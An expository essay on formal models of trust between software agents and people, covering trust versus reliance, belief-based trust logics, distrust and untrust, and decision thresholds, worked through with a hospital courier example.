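# Formal Models of Trust in Artificial Agents and Socio-Technical Systems

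## What does a formal model of trust represent?

Trust is one party's attitude towards another on whom it may have to depend. A formal model of trust describes this attitude in logic, probability or game theory, precisely enough for a program to compute with it. Computer scientists took up the problem in the 1990s, and Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis was an early attempt. The work has since spread to online markets, computer security and teams of people and machines. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) counts ten families of model for social networks alone, from reputation scores to neural networks.

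### A delivery

Suppose that a hospital laboratory uses a software agent, A, to arrange its transport. A must get a box of blood samples to a clinic by noon. One courier it could use is C, a program that dispatches vans for another company. C has carried four boxes for A before, and three arrived on time. A cannot see C's program, so it cannot determine which customers C drops when vans run short. It can query B, a third agent, which has used C more often and reports that eighteen of twenty deliveries arrived on time.

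A is the truster here and C is the trustee. The task is to carry the box to the clinic by noon. A's goal is for the clinic to receive samples it can still test. C can complete the task without achieving this goal, for example by arriving at 11.50 with samples that have spoiled in the sun. The context is anything about the occasion that affects C's performance, such as the weather, the traffic and the version of the program C is running. A's evidence is its record with C, written as a pair (r, s) that counts good and bad outcomes, here (3, 1).

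Whether A and C are agents depends on how they work. Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, adopts three criteria for agency from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, none of which requires a mind. An agent and its surroundings act on each other, the agent can change its own state without an outside prompt, and experience can alter the rules by which it changes. C qualifies if it takes orders and sends back van positions, reroutes a van unasked, and learns over the months which roads to avoid.

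A multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents, such as A, B and C. A socio-technical system also includes people and institutions, and its results depend on them and the machines together. The delivery is part of a socio-technical system if we include the laboratory staff, the van drivers, C's owners and whoever regulates medical transport, and there are then many more trust relations to model. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) separates a developer's trust in an agent that writes code, one agent's trust in another, and an organisation's trust in the whole arrangement. When agents pass code from one to the next and the result goes into a shared repository, each agent depends on the one before it and the organisation depends on them all.

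### Trust to do what?

The statement "A trusts C" is incomplete because it omits what A trusts C to do. A may trust C with a box due at noon but not with one due in twenty minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as generally a three-place relation, in which A trusts C to do X. A model that stores one number for C across all tasks averages over tasks that may have little in common.

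Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, adds context as a fourth place. Kearns used to lend a car to a friend who had just got an American licence, until the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Afterwards Kearns still trusted the friend to drive alone in the suburbs but not in the city, although the action was the same. Kearns considers and resists the objection that "driving in the city" is simply another action. For someone building a model, the choice is partly a matter of notation, but keeping task and context separate lets A ask how far a record made in dry weather applies in snow, whereas if "delivering in snow" is a task of its own, A has no record to start from.

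*A Trust Logic for the Varieties of Trust* (Tagliaferri and Aldini, 2019) builds context into the formalism. The model contains a set of scenarios in which an agent may have to assess trust, each with its own threshold at which a degree between 0 and 1 counts as trust. It can therefore represent someone who trusts a mechanic to fix cars but not to give financial advice.

A few philosophers think the two-place relation, "A trusts B", is more basic than the three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses Paul Faulkner's argument that an infant trusts its mother without having a task in mind. He may well be right about infants, but an agent choosing a courier always has a task in mind.

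### Trustworthiness, reliance and reputation

C's trustworthiness is its actual ability and disposition to get boxes to clinics on time, whatever anyone believes about it. Trust is A's attitude towards C. Suppose C is an excellent courier and its one late van was delayed by a burst water main. A, seeing one failure in four, may think poorly of C. Onora O'Neill, quoted in *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020), calls this misplaced mistrust, and the opposite error misplaced trust. Both errors can occur without carelessness. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) describes a joker who surrounds an impeccable person with evidence of untrustworthiness. Nobody who sees that evidence ought to trust the victim, even though the victim is as trustworthy as ever. A model works only from evidence, so at best it can produce trust that fits the evidence. Whether this is also appropriate trust, meaning trust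 that matches C's actual trustworthiness, depends on how good the evidence was.

Reliance is an action. A relies on C to deliver when it acts on the supposition that C will deliver, a definition that *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) adopts from Sanford Goldberg. If every other courier is busy, A may rely on C without trusting it, handing over the box while doubting that it will arrive by noon. A may also trust C entirely but send the laboratory's own van because it is idle. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept an AI system's advice despite reservations about the system. Durante, following the theory of Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, adds that trust as an attitude comes in degrees, but the decision to act on it does not. However confident A is in C, it must either hand over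 the box or keep it.

Reputation comes from the experience of others. *Reputation assessment* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2018) derives trust from the truster's own dealings and reputation from witnesses' reports. The two can conflict. C might have a good reputation because most of its customers care about polite drivers, while A, which cares only about punctuality, has repeatedly found it late. Tagliaferri and Aldini complain that computer scientists often confuse the two and build reputation systems where they needed a model of trust. A can use B's report in deciding whether to trust C, but the resulting trust is still A's own attitude, whereas a reputation describes how a whole community sees C.

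### Why proof of identity is not enough

An older approach from computer security is to decide whom to deal with by verifying their identity. C presents a digital certificate signed by an authority that both sides accept, and A checks mathematically that the message comes from C. Without this check, an impostor could collect the box, and A could not keep a record of C's deliveries because it would not know whose deliveries it was counting. But the certificate does not show whether C will deliver on time, since C held the same valid certificate on the day it was late.

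Other safeguards leave a similar gap. Durante distinguishes legal remedies, which compensate for a failure, from technical ones, which prevent it. Durante's example is a music producer whose contract compensates her if the band fails to perform, and who can have the band mime to a recording if it is in no condition to play. But if she wants to show that the band is great live, she has to depend on the musicians. Similarly, a refund does not get A its test results, and a lock that only the clinic can open keeps thieves out but does not make the van any faster.

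Kearns describes "zero trust" network design, which grants a device minimal permissions until it passes strong authentication checks, under the slogan "never trust, always verify". A should verify where it can, but nobody can verify a future event, such as an arrival at noon, before it happens.

### What a model supplies

A model of trust can include a definition, a measure, an update rule and a decision rule, though many models include only some of these. The definition gives the conditions under which A counts as trusting C with a task, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory is mainly a definition. The measure assigns a degree to the trust. The update rule specifies how new evidence changes that degree, and the decision rule turns the degree into a choice, which Marsh's model does with a threshold.

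A very crude model shows how the parts work together. In this model, A trusts C if A expects C to be on time, and the degree of trust is the share of past boxes that arrived on time. Taylor and colleagues find this kind of average in the simplest systems. The evidence (3, 1) gives a degree of 3/4, or 0.75. A uses C whenever the degree is at least 0.7, so A hands over the box. If it arrives late, the record becomes (3, 2) and the degree drops to 3/5, or 0.6, so A does not use C next time.

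Each of these parts can be criticized separately. The update rule should perhaps give old deliveries less weight than recent ones. The decision rule's threshold of 0.7 may be too low for blood samples and too high for stationery. Tagliaferri and Aldini point out a more common gap, which is that many models can compute new trust values from old ones but provide no way to compute the first.

### What A does not know

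The figure 0.75 does not show that A has observed only four deliveries. A courier that is late half the time would make exactly three of four deliveries on time with probability 4 × 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.25. For a courier that is on time nine times in ten, the probability is 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.29. The record therefore barely helps A tell these two couriers apart. After 300 punctual deliveries out of 400, the share would still be 0.75, but A could rule out both couriers with near certainty. Many models therefore give a certainty alongside the degree of trust, which rises as observations accumulate. When A has few observations of C, it may also use evidence about similar couriers. Taylor and colleagues give the example of taxis, where a large luggage space suggests an airport service before anyone has taken a ride.

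B's reports of twenty deliveries may mislead A. B may be lying, perhaps because it shares an owner with C, or it may be honest but count anything that arrives the same day as "on time". A therefore has to learn how B reports by comparing what B said with what A later saw for itself. Taylor and colleagues note that even a witness who always rates deliveries the opposite way from the truster is informative once the truster has understood the pattern.

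A truster may also face opacity, a lack of knowledge of the elements of a process that matter for judging its results. Suppose A had its own record of 400 deliveries by C and did not need B. A would know how punctual C is on days like those, but not whether last night's update changed how C plans its routes. If no richer customer had called in that time, A also would not know whether C abandons hospital boxes when one does. Grodzinsky and colleagues, whom Durante quotes, observe that a program may change itself dramatically several times during one slow exchange with a human. They conclude that people should not trust systems whose decision processes are obscure or hidden. This is hard to follow as a general policy. Kearns drives to work without understanding the carburettor and wears braces without knowing how the dentist reads X-rays, and checking everything first would take all day.

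A model that lumps all this together as "uncertainty" may lead A to wait for more deliveries when A needs to find a better witness or inspect the program.

### Trust or mere reliance?

Many philosophers would object that A's dealings with C, as described so far, involve no trust. On the usual view, trust requires something more than reliance, and the sign of it is that the trustee can betray the truster. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, repeat Annette Baier's example of Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them. For Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, trusting something is one way of treating it as a person, and they take no stance on whether an AI system could be a person.

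Ryan argues that the "rational" account of trust describes reliance rather than trust, at least for the narrow AI systems of 2020. The account requires only that A have confidence in C, believe C competent and be vulnerable to what C does, and A can meet these conditions when C is such a system. But C feels no goodwill towards A and cannot bear responsibility for its actions, so it can disappoint A but not betray A. Ryan also worries that talk of trusting the machine lets the company that built it escape blame.

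Kelp and Simion argue that machines can be trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that anything with a function has obligations of a kind. When working normally in normal conditions, a heart ought to pump blood and a satnav ought to find the route. If betrayal means failing to do what others were entitled to expect, a machine can betray too. J. Adam Carter objected that YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching, could then count as fully trustworthy while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy to keep people watching, which seems right to them. The objection is much weaker once the task is named. Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, have little patience for the whole argument, because people already trust these systems and could use help doing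 it well.

A reader who agrees with Ryan can treat most formal models as models of rational reliance without losing any theorems. But motive still matters for predicting behavior. Ryan retells Nancy Potter's case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His record is spotless, but it would be rash to expect him to keep treating them well if the law changed. A has the same problem if C delivers hospital boxes on time only while an inspector is checking them, because no number of deliveries from inspected weeks can show that C's punctuality depends on the inspector.

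## What must an agent believe in order to trust another?

Suppose a courier, C, delivers hospital boxes on time only in weeks when an inspector is checking. C is able to deliver on time but is unwilling to in other weeks. A courier with slow vans might have the same record because it is often unable to deliver on time. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers in Rome, built a theory of trust on distinctions like this in the late 1990s, and logicians have been formalising it since. In their theory, an agent A's trust in C consists of a goal and several beliefs about C. C's delivery record matters because it can support those beliefs.

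### The four conditions

In the version that most of the logics adopt, A trusts C to do an action α in order to achieve φ when four things hold:

- A has the goal φ.
- A believes that C would achieve φ by doing α.
- A believes that C is able to do α.
- A believes that C is going to do α.

In the delivery example, α is carrying the box to the clinic by noon, and φ is the clinic getting samples it can test. A may be sure that C can and will arrive by noon, yet still not trust C in this sense, because A expects the samples to spoil in the van.

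Unlike forecasting, trust requires the truster to have a goal. A might confidently predict that a stranger's van will reach the clinic at noon, but this is only a prediction if A has nothing at stake. The truster need not be actively pursuing the goal. Nygren (2015), in *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments*, repeats Castelfranchi and Falcone's example of trusting another person to pay her own taxes. The truster may never have thought about this, but would be upset to learn that she had not paid, which suggests that the truster had the goal all along.

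Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, give a longer list of beliefs for trustees that have minds. The truster should also believe that the trustee will not change its mind, that the trustee knows it is capable, and that the truster needs the trustee or at least does better with its help. They argue against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that the word "trust" adds nothing to an analysis of commercial risk. They concede that if trust were only a subjective probability, Williamson would be right to drop the word. But a truster can have good reason to treat two trustees differently even when it assigns them the same probability of success.

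Their own formula for the degree of trust illustrates this. It multiplies the truster's degrees of belief in the trustee's opportunity, ability and willingness. Suppose the roads are clear, so opportunity is 1 for both C and a rival courier, D. A puts C's ability at 0.95 and its willingness at 0.8, and puts D's ability at 0.8 and its willingness at 0.95. A's degree of trust in each courier is then 0.76. A could improve its chances with C by offering a bonus for punctuality, but a bonus would do little for D, which needs faster vans.

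Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that they are, which seems doubtful. A courier that doubts it can arrive by noon may not seriously intend to, which is a natural reason to include the trustee's self-confidence on the list. A should also keep the separate factors, because the product, 0.76, doesn't show whether ability or willingness is the weak point.

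### A small logic of control and attempt

In *A minimal logic of trust*, Herzig tries to express the four conditions in the simplest logic that can. The first layer of the logic describes the world and leaves out agents' beliefs. It has three kinds of atomic statement: a plain fact p, the statement cᵢp that agent i controls p, and the statement tᵢp that agent i is attempting to change p. A valuation is a list of the true atomic statements, and all others are false.

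Herzig's running example has two agents in a room. Let h mean that the heating is on and w that the window is closed. The valuation is

V = {t₁h, t₁w, c₁h, c₂w}.

Neither h nor w is on the list, so the heating is off and the window is open. Agent 1 is attempting to change both. It controls the heating, but only agent 2 controls the window, and agent 2 is attempting nothing.

Each valuation has exactly one successor, which describes the next moment. A fact flips if some agent both controls it and is attempting to change it, and otherwise it stays the same. Control never changes. An attempt to change a fact continues until the fact flips. In V, the heating therefore comes on and the window stays open. Agent 1 stops attempting to change the heating but keeps attempting to change the window, so the successor is {h, t₁w, c₁h, c₂w}. Herzig writes Xφ for "φ holds next", so Xh is true in V and Xw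 is false.

(One of Herzig's axioms does not fit this rule. According to the axiom, agent 1's attempt on the window would continue even after agent 2 had closed it, and agent 1 would then be attempting to open a window that it wanted shut.)

The logic also has an operator for historical necessity. The formula □φ means that φ holds whatever the agents attempt. To evaluate it, we keep the facts and the control statements fixed and check φ under every combination of attempts. With two agents and two facts, there are sixteen combinations. In V, □Xh is false because agent 1 might have left the heating alone. □X¬w, which means that the window is bound to stay open, is also false because agent 2 might have closed it. Herzig later prints the valuation without c₂w, so that nobody controls the window and □X¬w is true.

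### From control to trust

The second layer adds beliefs, using the standard possible-worlds model. Each world has its own valuation, and each agent considers some of the worlds possible. Agent i believes ψ, written Bᵢψ, if ψ is true in all the worlds that i considers possible. Each agent always considers at least one world possible, so no agent believes a contradiction.

An action, for Herzig, is a pair of sets. The first contains the facts that the trustee changes and the second the facts that it leaves alone. The second set makes it possible to trust someone to refrain from something, as Herzig trusts the French Covid app TousAntiCovid not to reveal his position to the police. The remaining definitions are as follows:

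- Can(j, act): j controls every fact in both sets.
- Will(j, act): j is attempting to change every fact in the first set and no fact in the second.
- Causes(j, act, φ) = □((Can(j, act) ∧ Will(j, act)) → φ): if j can and will do the action, φ follows whatever the other agents attempt.
- Goal(i, φ) = Bᵢ□(Prefᵢ → φ): i believes that φ holds in every future that i prefers, where Prefᵢ is a formula describing those futures.
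- Trust(i, j, act, φ) = Goal(i, φ) ∧ Bᵢ Causes(j, act, φ) ∧ Bᵢ Can(j, act) ∧ Bᵢ Will(j, act).

Suppose that both agents believe exactly what is true in V. Agent 2 is cold and prefers futures in which the heating is on next, so Pref₂ is Xh. Agent 2 then trusts agent 1 to flip the heating in order to obtain Xh. The goal condition holds trivially. Can holds because c₁h is in V, and Will holds because t₁h is in V. Causes holds because the heating is off in all sixteen combinations of attempts, so it comes on whenever agent 1 attempts to change it.

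Agent 1 wants the window closed and considers whether to trust agent 2 to close it. Goal, Can and Causes hold, but t₂w is not in V, so Will fails and agent 1 does not trust agent 2. In the version without c₂w, Can also fails.

Trust depends on what the truster believes, so it can disappear while the facts stay the same. In the heating example, agent 1 is about to turn the heating on. If agent 2 also considers possible a world in which agent 1 is ignoring the heating, agent 2 no longer believes that Will holds and so no longer trusts agent 1.

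Actions flip facts, so the definitions have the odd consequence that agent 2's trust requires a belief that the heating is currently off. If agent 2 thinks the heating may already be on, Causes fails, since flipping it would turn it off. *A simple logic of trust based on propositional assignments* formalises the same theory but avoids this problem, because its actions set a fact to true or to false.

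Causes is too lenient because it counts outcomes that would have happened anyway. In the version where nobody controls the window, agent 1 "causes" the window to stay open by turning on the heating. Causes is also too strict, because it has to hold whatever anyone attempts. Once the heating is on, agent 2 cannot trust agent 1 to leave it on if a third agent also controls the heating, even if the third agent does not intend to touch it.

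A more serious problem is that an agent with unattainable preferences has every goal. Suppose agent 2 cares only about having the window closed and knows that nobody controls it. No possible future satisfies Pref₂, so "if Pref₂, then Xh" is vacuously true in every possible future. Agent 2 then has the goal that the heating be on and trusts agent 1 to turn it on, despite not caring about the heating. Requiring the truster to believe that some preferred future is possible would fix this.

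### Distrust, mistrust and untrust

Everyday English hardly distinguishes distrust from mistrust, so writers on trust have assigned the words as they liked. Herzig describes mistrust as having no information about the trustee, which leads the truster to look for some. Distrust is a belief that the trustee does not deserve trust and is going to do the truster harm, which leads the truster to keep away. With i as the truster and the other arguments left out, the formulas are:

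- Mistrust = Goal ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Causes ∧ Can ∧ Will)
- Distrust = Goal ∧ Bᵢ(Causes ∧ Can ∧ ¬Will)

These do not match the descriptions. In V, agent 1 believes that agent 2 could close the window but will not, so agent 1 distrusts agent 2. Because beliefs are consistent, agent 1 does not also believe that agent 2 will close it. The formula for mistrust is therefore true too, even though agent 1 has complete information about agent 2. The same reasoning works in every case, so distrust always implies mistrust. Mistrust is equivalent to having the goal and not trusting.

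The formula for distrust also handles incompetence poorly, because it requires a belief that the trustee is able to do the task. If agent 1 believes that agent 2 cannot close the window, agent 1 mistrusts agent 2 but does not distrust it. Similarly, a hospital that had watched a courier lose ten boxes through clumsiness would only mistrust the courier. The formula also doesn't require anything bad of the trustee. Agent 1 can distrust agent 2 even if agent 2 is reading a book, unaware that anyone wants the window closed.

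The same logic allows a better definition. Let S stand for Causes ∧ Can ∧ Will. An agent with the goal trusts if it believes S, distrusts if it believes ¬S, and has no view if it believes neither. Exactly one of these is always true, and the definition correctly counts the clumsy courier as a case of distrust. Its account of distrust is still a little broad, because it includes believing that the action would not serve the goal, which need not be the trustee's fault.

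According to Nygren, Castelfranchi and Falcone use the words differently. For them, distrust involves a belief that the trustee is incapable or unwilling, and a truster with no evaluation either way has a "lack of trust". They use "mistrust" only when the truster believes that the trustee is able and willing to do the opposite of what the truster wants. If A thinks that C would deliberately take the samples to a competitor, A mistrusts C in their sense.

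In *The Semantics of Untrustworthiness*, Primiero and Kosolosky apply the words "mistrust" and "distrust" to information. In their example, Alice needs to catch a train. Bob gives her the wrong departure time because he has forgotten that the clocks changed, and she mistrusts the message. He also recommends a taxi, knowing that the Underground is faster, because he hopes she will miss the train. She distrusts that message. A model that represents only that Alice does not trust Bob cannot distinguish the honest mistake from the lie. Primiero and Kosolosky also warn that if distrust is treated as negated trust, two negatives can make a positive, so that Alice ends up trusting Carol because Alice does not trust Bob and Bob does not trust Carol.

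Untrust lies between trust and distrust. *Can We See It?*, a chapter of a textbook by Stephen Marsh, describes trust as a continuum with a threshold above which the truster is willing to say "I trust you". C's second late delivery took A's trust in C just below that threshold. A still expected C to be on time more often than not, so it would be odd to say that A distrusted C, but A was not prepared to hand over the box. A logic in which trust is either present or absent cannot represent this state.

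### What the simplification buys

The difficulty of a logic is measured partly by its satisfiability problem, the task of deciding whether a given formula can be true. For the standard logic of agency, which describes agents "seeing to it that" something is the case, this problem is NEXPTIME-complete. Problems in this class can take exponential time even for a machine that guesses correctly at every step. Herzig puts the belief-free layer of the minimal logic at PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve the problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. This is probably a substantial improvement, though nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Herzig supports the PSPACE result by observing that □ works like a quantifier over attempts, but does not give a full proof.

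Trust is defined in terms of beliefs, however, and Herzig only conjectures that the complexity stays the same when the logic includes them. The usual logic of belief is already PSPACE-hard for two or more agents, so if the conjecture holds, combining the layers adds no further complexity. A more practical benefit is that the models are compact, which makes it more feasible to use a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a given description of a system.

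The minimal logic is simpler because it can express less. An agent can make a particular fact true but cannot ensure that at least one of two facts is true. Goals can concern only the physical layer, so A can have the goal that the box arrives by noon but not the goal of knowing by noon whether it has arrived.

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, had earlier formalised the same theory in a much richer logic, with operators for time, belief, preference and action. *A logic of trust and reputation* (2010) developed the approach further. In their logic, C is able to do α if there is some way for C to carry it out, and C's doing α has the power to achieve φ if φ holds after every way of carrying it out. They mention that a more elaborate version could require only that α raise the probability of φ. C intends to do α if C prefers to be doing it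 now. They also point out that power often requires knowledge. For example, a thief cannot open a safe without knowing the combination. Herzig's Can requires only control, so it would count the thief as able to open the safe.

The richer logic also allows trust when the truster has no present need. If A has no box to send today, A does not have the goal and so does not trust C on the four conditions, although A may be prepared to use C next week. Herzig and colleagues use "occurrent trust" for trust in an action here and now, and "dispositional trust" for trust in a general readiness to act. For dispositional trust, A must not rule out having the goal one day, and must believe that C will be able, effective and willing whenever certain conditions hold. For instance, C is able if it has a van free, effective if the road is open, and willing if A has paid. They prove that dispositional trust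 becomes occurrent trust once A has the goal and believes that all these conditions hold.

This lets A represent the courier that behaves well only under inspection, by making "an inspector is checking" the condition for C's willingness. In a week when A believes there is no inspection, A can no longer derive that C will deliver. However, A cannot use the logic to find out what the condition is.

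The conditions may also be incompatible. C might have vans free only on quiet days and be willing to carry hospital boxes only on busy days, when it can charge more. A would then have dispositional trust in C that could never become occurrent trust. Herzig and colleagues notice this and suggest also requiring that the truster consider it possible for the conditions and the goal to hold together.

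### Trust without mental states

Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, argues that theories of this kind assume too much about what goes on inside the agents. His case study is a car insurance system in which an insurer, a call centre, a claims consultant and garages must work together. Its designer needs to record that a garage depends on the insurer to pay for repairs, but may know nothing about either's beliefs or plans. Singh therefore treats trust as basic. The formula T(r, u), for a given truster and trustee, means that the truster trusts the trustee to bring about u if r holds. For example, with A as truster and C as trustee, T(pay, deliver) means that A trusts C to deliver if payment is made.

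A model of this logic contains, for each moment, pair of agents and condition, the set of outcomes that the truster trusts the trustee to bring about. Postulates restrict these sets. The truster cannot trust the trustee for both u and not-u on the same condition. If it trusts the trustee for u and for v on the same condition, it trusts the trustee for both together. The trust becomes unconditional when the condition comes true, and it ends when u comes true because there is nothing left to wait for. For example, a driver's trust in a garage to repair a car becomes unconditional when the driver brings the car in, and ends when the garage repairs it.

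Singh compares these postulates to the rules of probability, which limit which beliefs fit together without determining what anyone should believe. By that standard, at least one of them looks too strong. Under Singh's "tighten" postulate, a truster who trusts the trustee on some condition also trusts the trustee on any stronger condition, unless the stronger condition already guarantees the outcome. This is harmless in his example, where someone who trusts a customer to pay a dollar for a coffee can also trust the customer to pay a dollar for a coffee and a cookie. But given T(pay, deliver), the postulate also implies that A trusts C to deliver if A pays and there is a blizzard. Singh would presumably reply that "no blizzard" was an unstated part of the original condition, since he allows for implicit preconditions and suggests writing them into the antecedent. A would then have to list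 every circumstance that could prevent delivery.

His formula for misplaced trust also needs a small correction. When A trusts C to deliver if A pays, and C does not deliver, the formula counts A's trust as misplaced even if A never paid. It should also require that the condition was met.

Singh's logic does not explain why A trusts C. It can include trust that C has a capability or means well, but it has no rule by which these support trust that C will deliver. When a box arrives late, A learns that the dependence failed, but the logic does not help A decide whether to offer a bonus or find a courier with faster vans. But Singh's logic is meant to describe how a system fits together, and he says that an agent may implement these dependences using beliefs. A designer could use his logic for the connections between agents, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory inside each agent.

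### Do programs have beliefs and goals?

Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, but the trustee can be anything. Their 1998 paper, *Principles of trust for MAS*, begins with reliance on objects and tools and works up to trust between people. In their view, whether a booking program can trust anybody depends on whether it has goals and beliefs.

Formally, the question is whether A's stored information behaves like beliefs in the logic. A's planner looks up C's fleet in a database and acts on what it finds, which is much of what we would want from a belief. But the logic also requires that beliefs be consistent and that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. A program with two databases that contain conflicting information about C's fleet fails the first requirement, and no real program meets the second. People fail both too,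 so these failures are no special objection to programs, but they are a reason to treat the logic as an idealisation. *And so, to Calculations*, another chapter of Marsh's textbook, sets the philosophical question aside for now because systems sometimes behave as if they were thinking in terms of trust.

The trustee's case is different because A usually cannot look inside C. The minimal logic has an unexpected advantage here because Herzig counts attempts as part of the physical world. To believe that C will act, A only needs to believe that C is about to issue the relevant command. The richer logic also requires a belief about what C prefers. One can read this as a belief about which job C's scheduler ranks highest, but A has to infer the ranking from what C does.

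*What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* considers the argument that people can only rely on artificial agents, since trust concerns motives and predictability is what matters in a machine. Durante replies that full predictability would leave only reliance, but that agents that keep adapting to one another are not fully predictable. Durante also thinks a truster can assess an artificial agent's persistence or its ability to handle anomalies much as Castelfranchi and Falcone describe. This seems right for a program that adjusts a few variables as it learns. Durante admits it is much less clear for one that rewrites its own code, because it may be hard to say whether the truster is still dealing with the same agent.

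Attributing willingness to a courier program C is useful if it helps A predict what C will do. A could offer C a higher fee for a month. If C becomes punctual, its scheduler was probably giving the vans to better-paying customers, and A was right to attribute the delays to unwillingness. If C is still late, slow vans become the more likely explanation. If no fee, penalty or inspection ever changes what C does, A can drop the notion of willingness and ask only under what conditions C delivers on time.

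## When does trust lead to a decision to rely?

A truster can believe that a courier is able and willing to deliver on time, but not be sure enough to hand over a box of blood samples. Stephen Marsh's textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* distinguishes how much trust the truster has in a situation from how much it needs. Logics of belief deal mainly with the trust it has, but a decision to rely also requires a way to work out how much is enough.

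### Marsh's threshold

In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) gives a formula for each quantity. As far as he could find, nobody had formalised trust for use in a program before. He represents trust as a number from −1 up to, but not including, 1. Complete distrust is −1, and 0 can mean that the truster is impartial or has only just met the trustee. He excludes 1, which would mean blind trust, because he thinks trusting someone requires some consideration of them, and a blind truster no longer gives any.

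Marsh separates three kinds of trust:

- Basic trust is the truster's general disposition to trust, formed by all its experience and directed at nobody in particular.
- General trust is trust in a particular agent, whatever the situation.
- Situational trust is trust in that agent in one situation.

Only situational trust enters the decision directly. Its formula is

situational trust = U × I × T,

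where U is the utility of the situation to the truster (from −1 to 1), I is its importance (from 0 to 1), and T is an estimate of general trust based on similar dealings in the past. An optimist uses the highest trust value it remembers, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the mean. The truster cooperates if situational trust exceeds a cooperation threshold:

threshold = I × risk / (competence + T).

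In Marsh's example, two agents have furniture to move that is too heavy for either to move alone. One agent estimates U = 0.8, I = 0.5 and T = 0.63, so its situational trust in the other is 0.252. It puts the risk at 0.4 and the other's competence at 0.7, which gives a threshold of 0.5 × 0.4/1.33, or about 0.150. Its trust exceeds the threshold, so it accepts help. In a variation, T is only 0.25, the importance I is 0.85, the risk is 0.3 and the competence is 0.8. Situational trust is then 0.17, below the threshold of 0.243, so the agent refuses or looks for a safeguard, such as moving each piece a little at a time.

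The job in the variation is more important, which raises the threshold, as Marsh remarks. But importance also multiplies the other side of the comparison, so it cancels, and the agent would have refused at any importance above zero. Importance does matter when the trustee is a stranger, because Marsh then uses it to estimate competence. At zero importance both sides are 0, and since 0 does not exceed 0, the agent will never cooperate under Marsh's rule, although he concludes that it always will. He also considers dividing by importance in the threshold, for jobs too urgent to leave undone. Importance then does not cancel, and more important jobs are more likely to go ahead.

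Negative values cause a worse problem. If U and T are both −0.5 and I is 1, situational trust is +0.25, the same as if U and T were both +0.5. Marsh calls this an anomaly but thinks it useful, because a truster that does not want a job done can count on a distrusted agent not to do it. However, the decision rule then gives the wrong result. With a risk of 0.1 and a competence of 1, the threshold is 0.2, which is below 0.25, so the truster goes ahead with a job it does not want, with an agent it distrusts.

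Distrust can also make the threshold negative. Let A be the hospital laboratory's agent and C the courier, with U = 0.8, I = 0.5 and T = −0.5. A's situational trust is −0.2. If A puts the risk at 0.4 and C's competence at 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.4/(−0.2) = −1. Since −0.2 is greater than −1, A hands its samples to a courier it distrusts and whose competence it rates low. If A then learns that C's competence is 0.6, the threshold rises to 2 and A stops using C. Marsh recognises that negative thresholds make no sense and suggests removing T from the threshold, as in an earlier version of his model. With a competence of 0.3, the threshold would then be about 0.67 and A would refuse.

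### Probability and stakes

Marsh took the idea of a variable threshold from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who argued that we need more trust when misplacing it would harm us more than doing nothing would. A soldier who walks around a trench in sight of the enemy, relying on an unspoken truce, needs a great deal of trust. The expected-utility rule of decision theory captures this variation in the threshold without Marsh's difficulties with signs.

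Suppose that A gains G if C delivers on time, loses L if C fails, and gets 0 if it does not send the box. If A thinks that C will succeed with probability p, relying on C has an expected utility of pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose the probability of success, p, is 0.8 and the gain from success, G, is 2. If the loss from failure is 5, the threshold is 5/7, or 0.714, and A should rely on C, with an expected utility of 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. If the samples are irreplaceable and the loss is 10, the threshold rises to 10/12, or 0.833. The expected utility of relying on C is then 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, so A should keep the box, even though its belief about C has not changed. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would be right only if the loss from failure were always two and a third times the gain from success.

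The expected-utility rule also treats strangers more sensibly than Marsh's model, in which a truster with zero trust never cooperates if there is any risk, however much it stands to gain. Under the expected-utility rule, a truster that thinks a stranger is as likely to succeed as to fail should rely on the stranger whenever the gain is larger than the loss.

The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If the laboratory's own van is free and worth 0.8 to A, then C, at 0.6, is the worse choice even when failure costs only 5. A higher cost of failure can also be a reason to use C. Suppose that the box has to go today, and that a cheaper courier succeeds 70 per cent of the time while C charges 0.9 more. Turning a failure into a success is worth 7 when failure costs 5, and 12 when it costs 10. C is 10 percentage points more reliable, which is worth 0.7 in the first case and 1.2 in the second,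 so A should pay for C only when failure costs 10. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a threshold of this kind for choosing between an AI agent and a chat assistant. The agent's reliability must exceed the assistant's by at least the agent's extra cost in time and friction, divided by the expected cost of a failure.

So far C has only had to carry out a task, but A might also let C choose, for instance between routes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses a truster who hands over a choice to an agent that has the same payoffs but different beliefs. Delegating is best if the truster expects a higher payoff from whatever the agent would choose than from her own best option. Delegating is at least as good as choosing for herself in every possible decision only if she has "total trust", which amounts to complete deference to the agent's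 expectations. This condition is very demanding, but A rarely needs to meet it, because A can leave the route to C, which knows the traffic, and decide for itself whether the samples need a refrigerated van.

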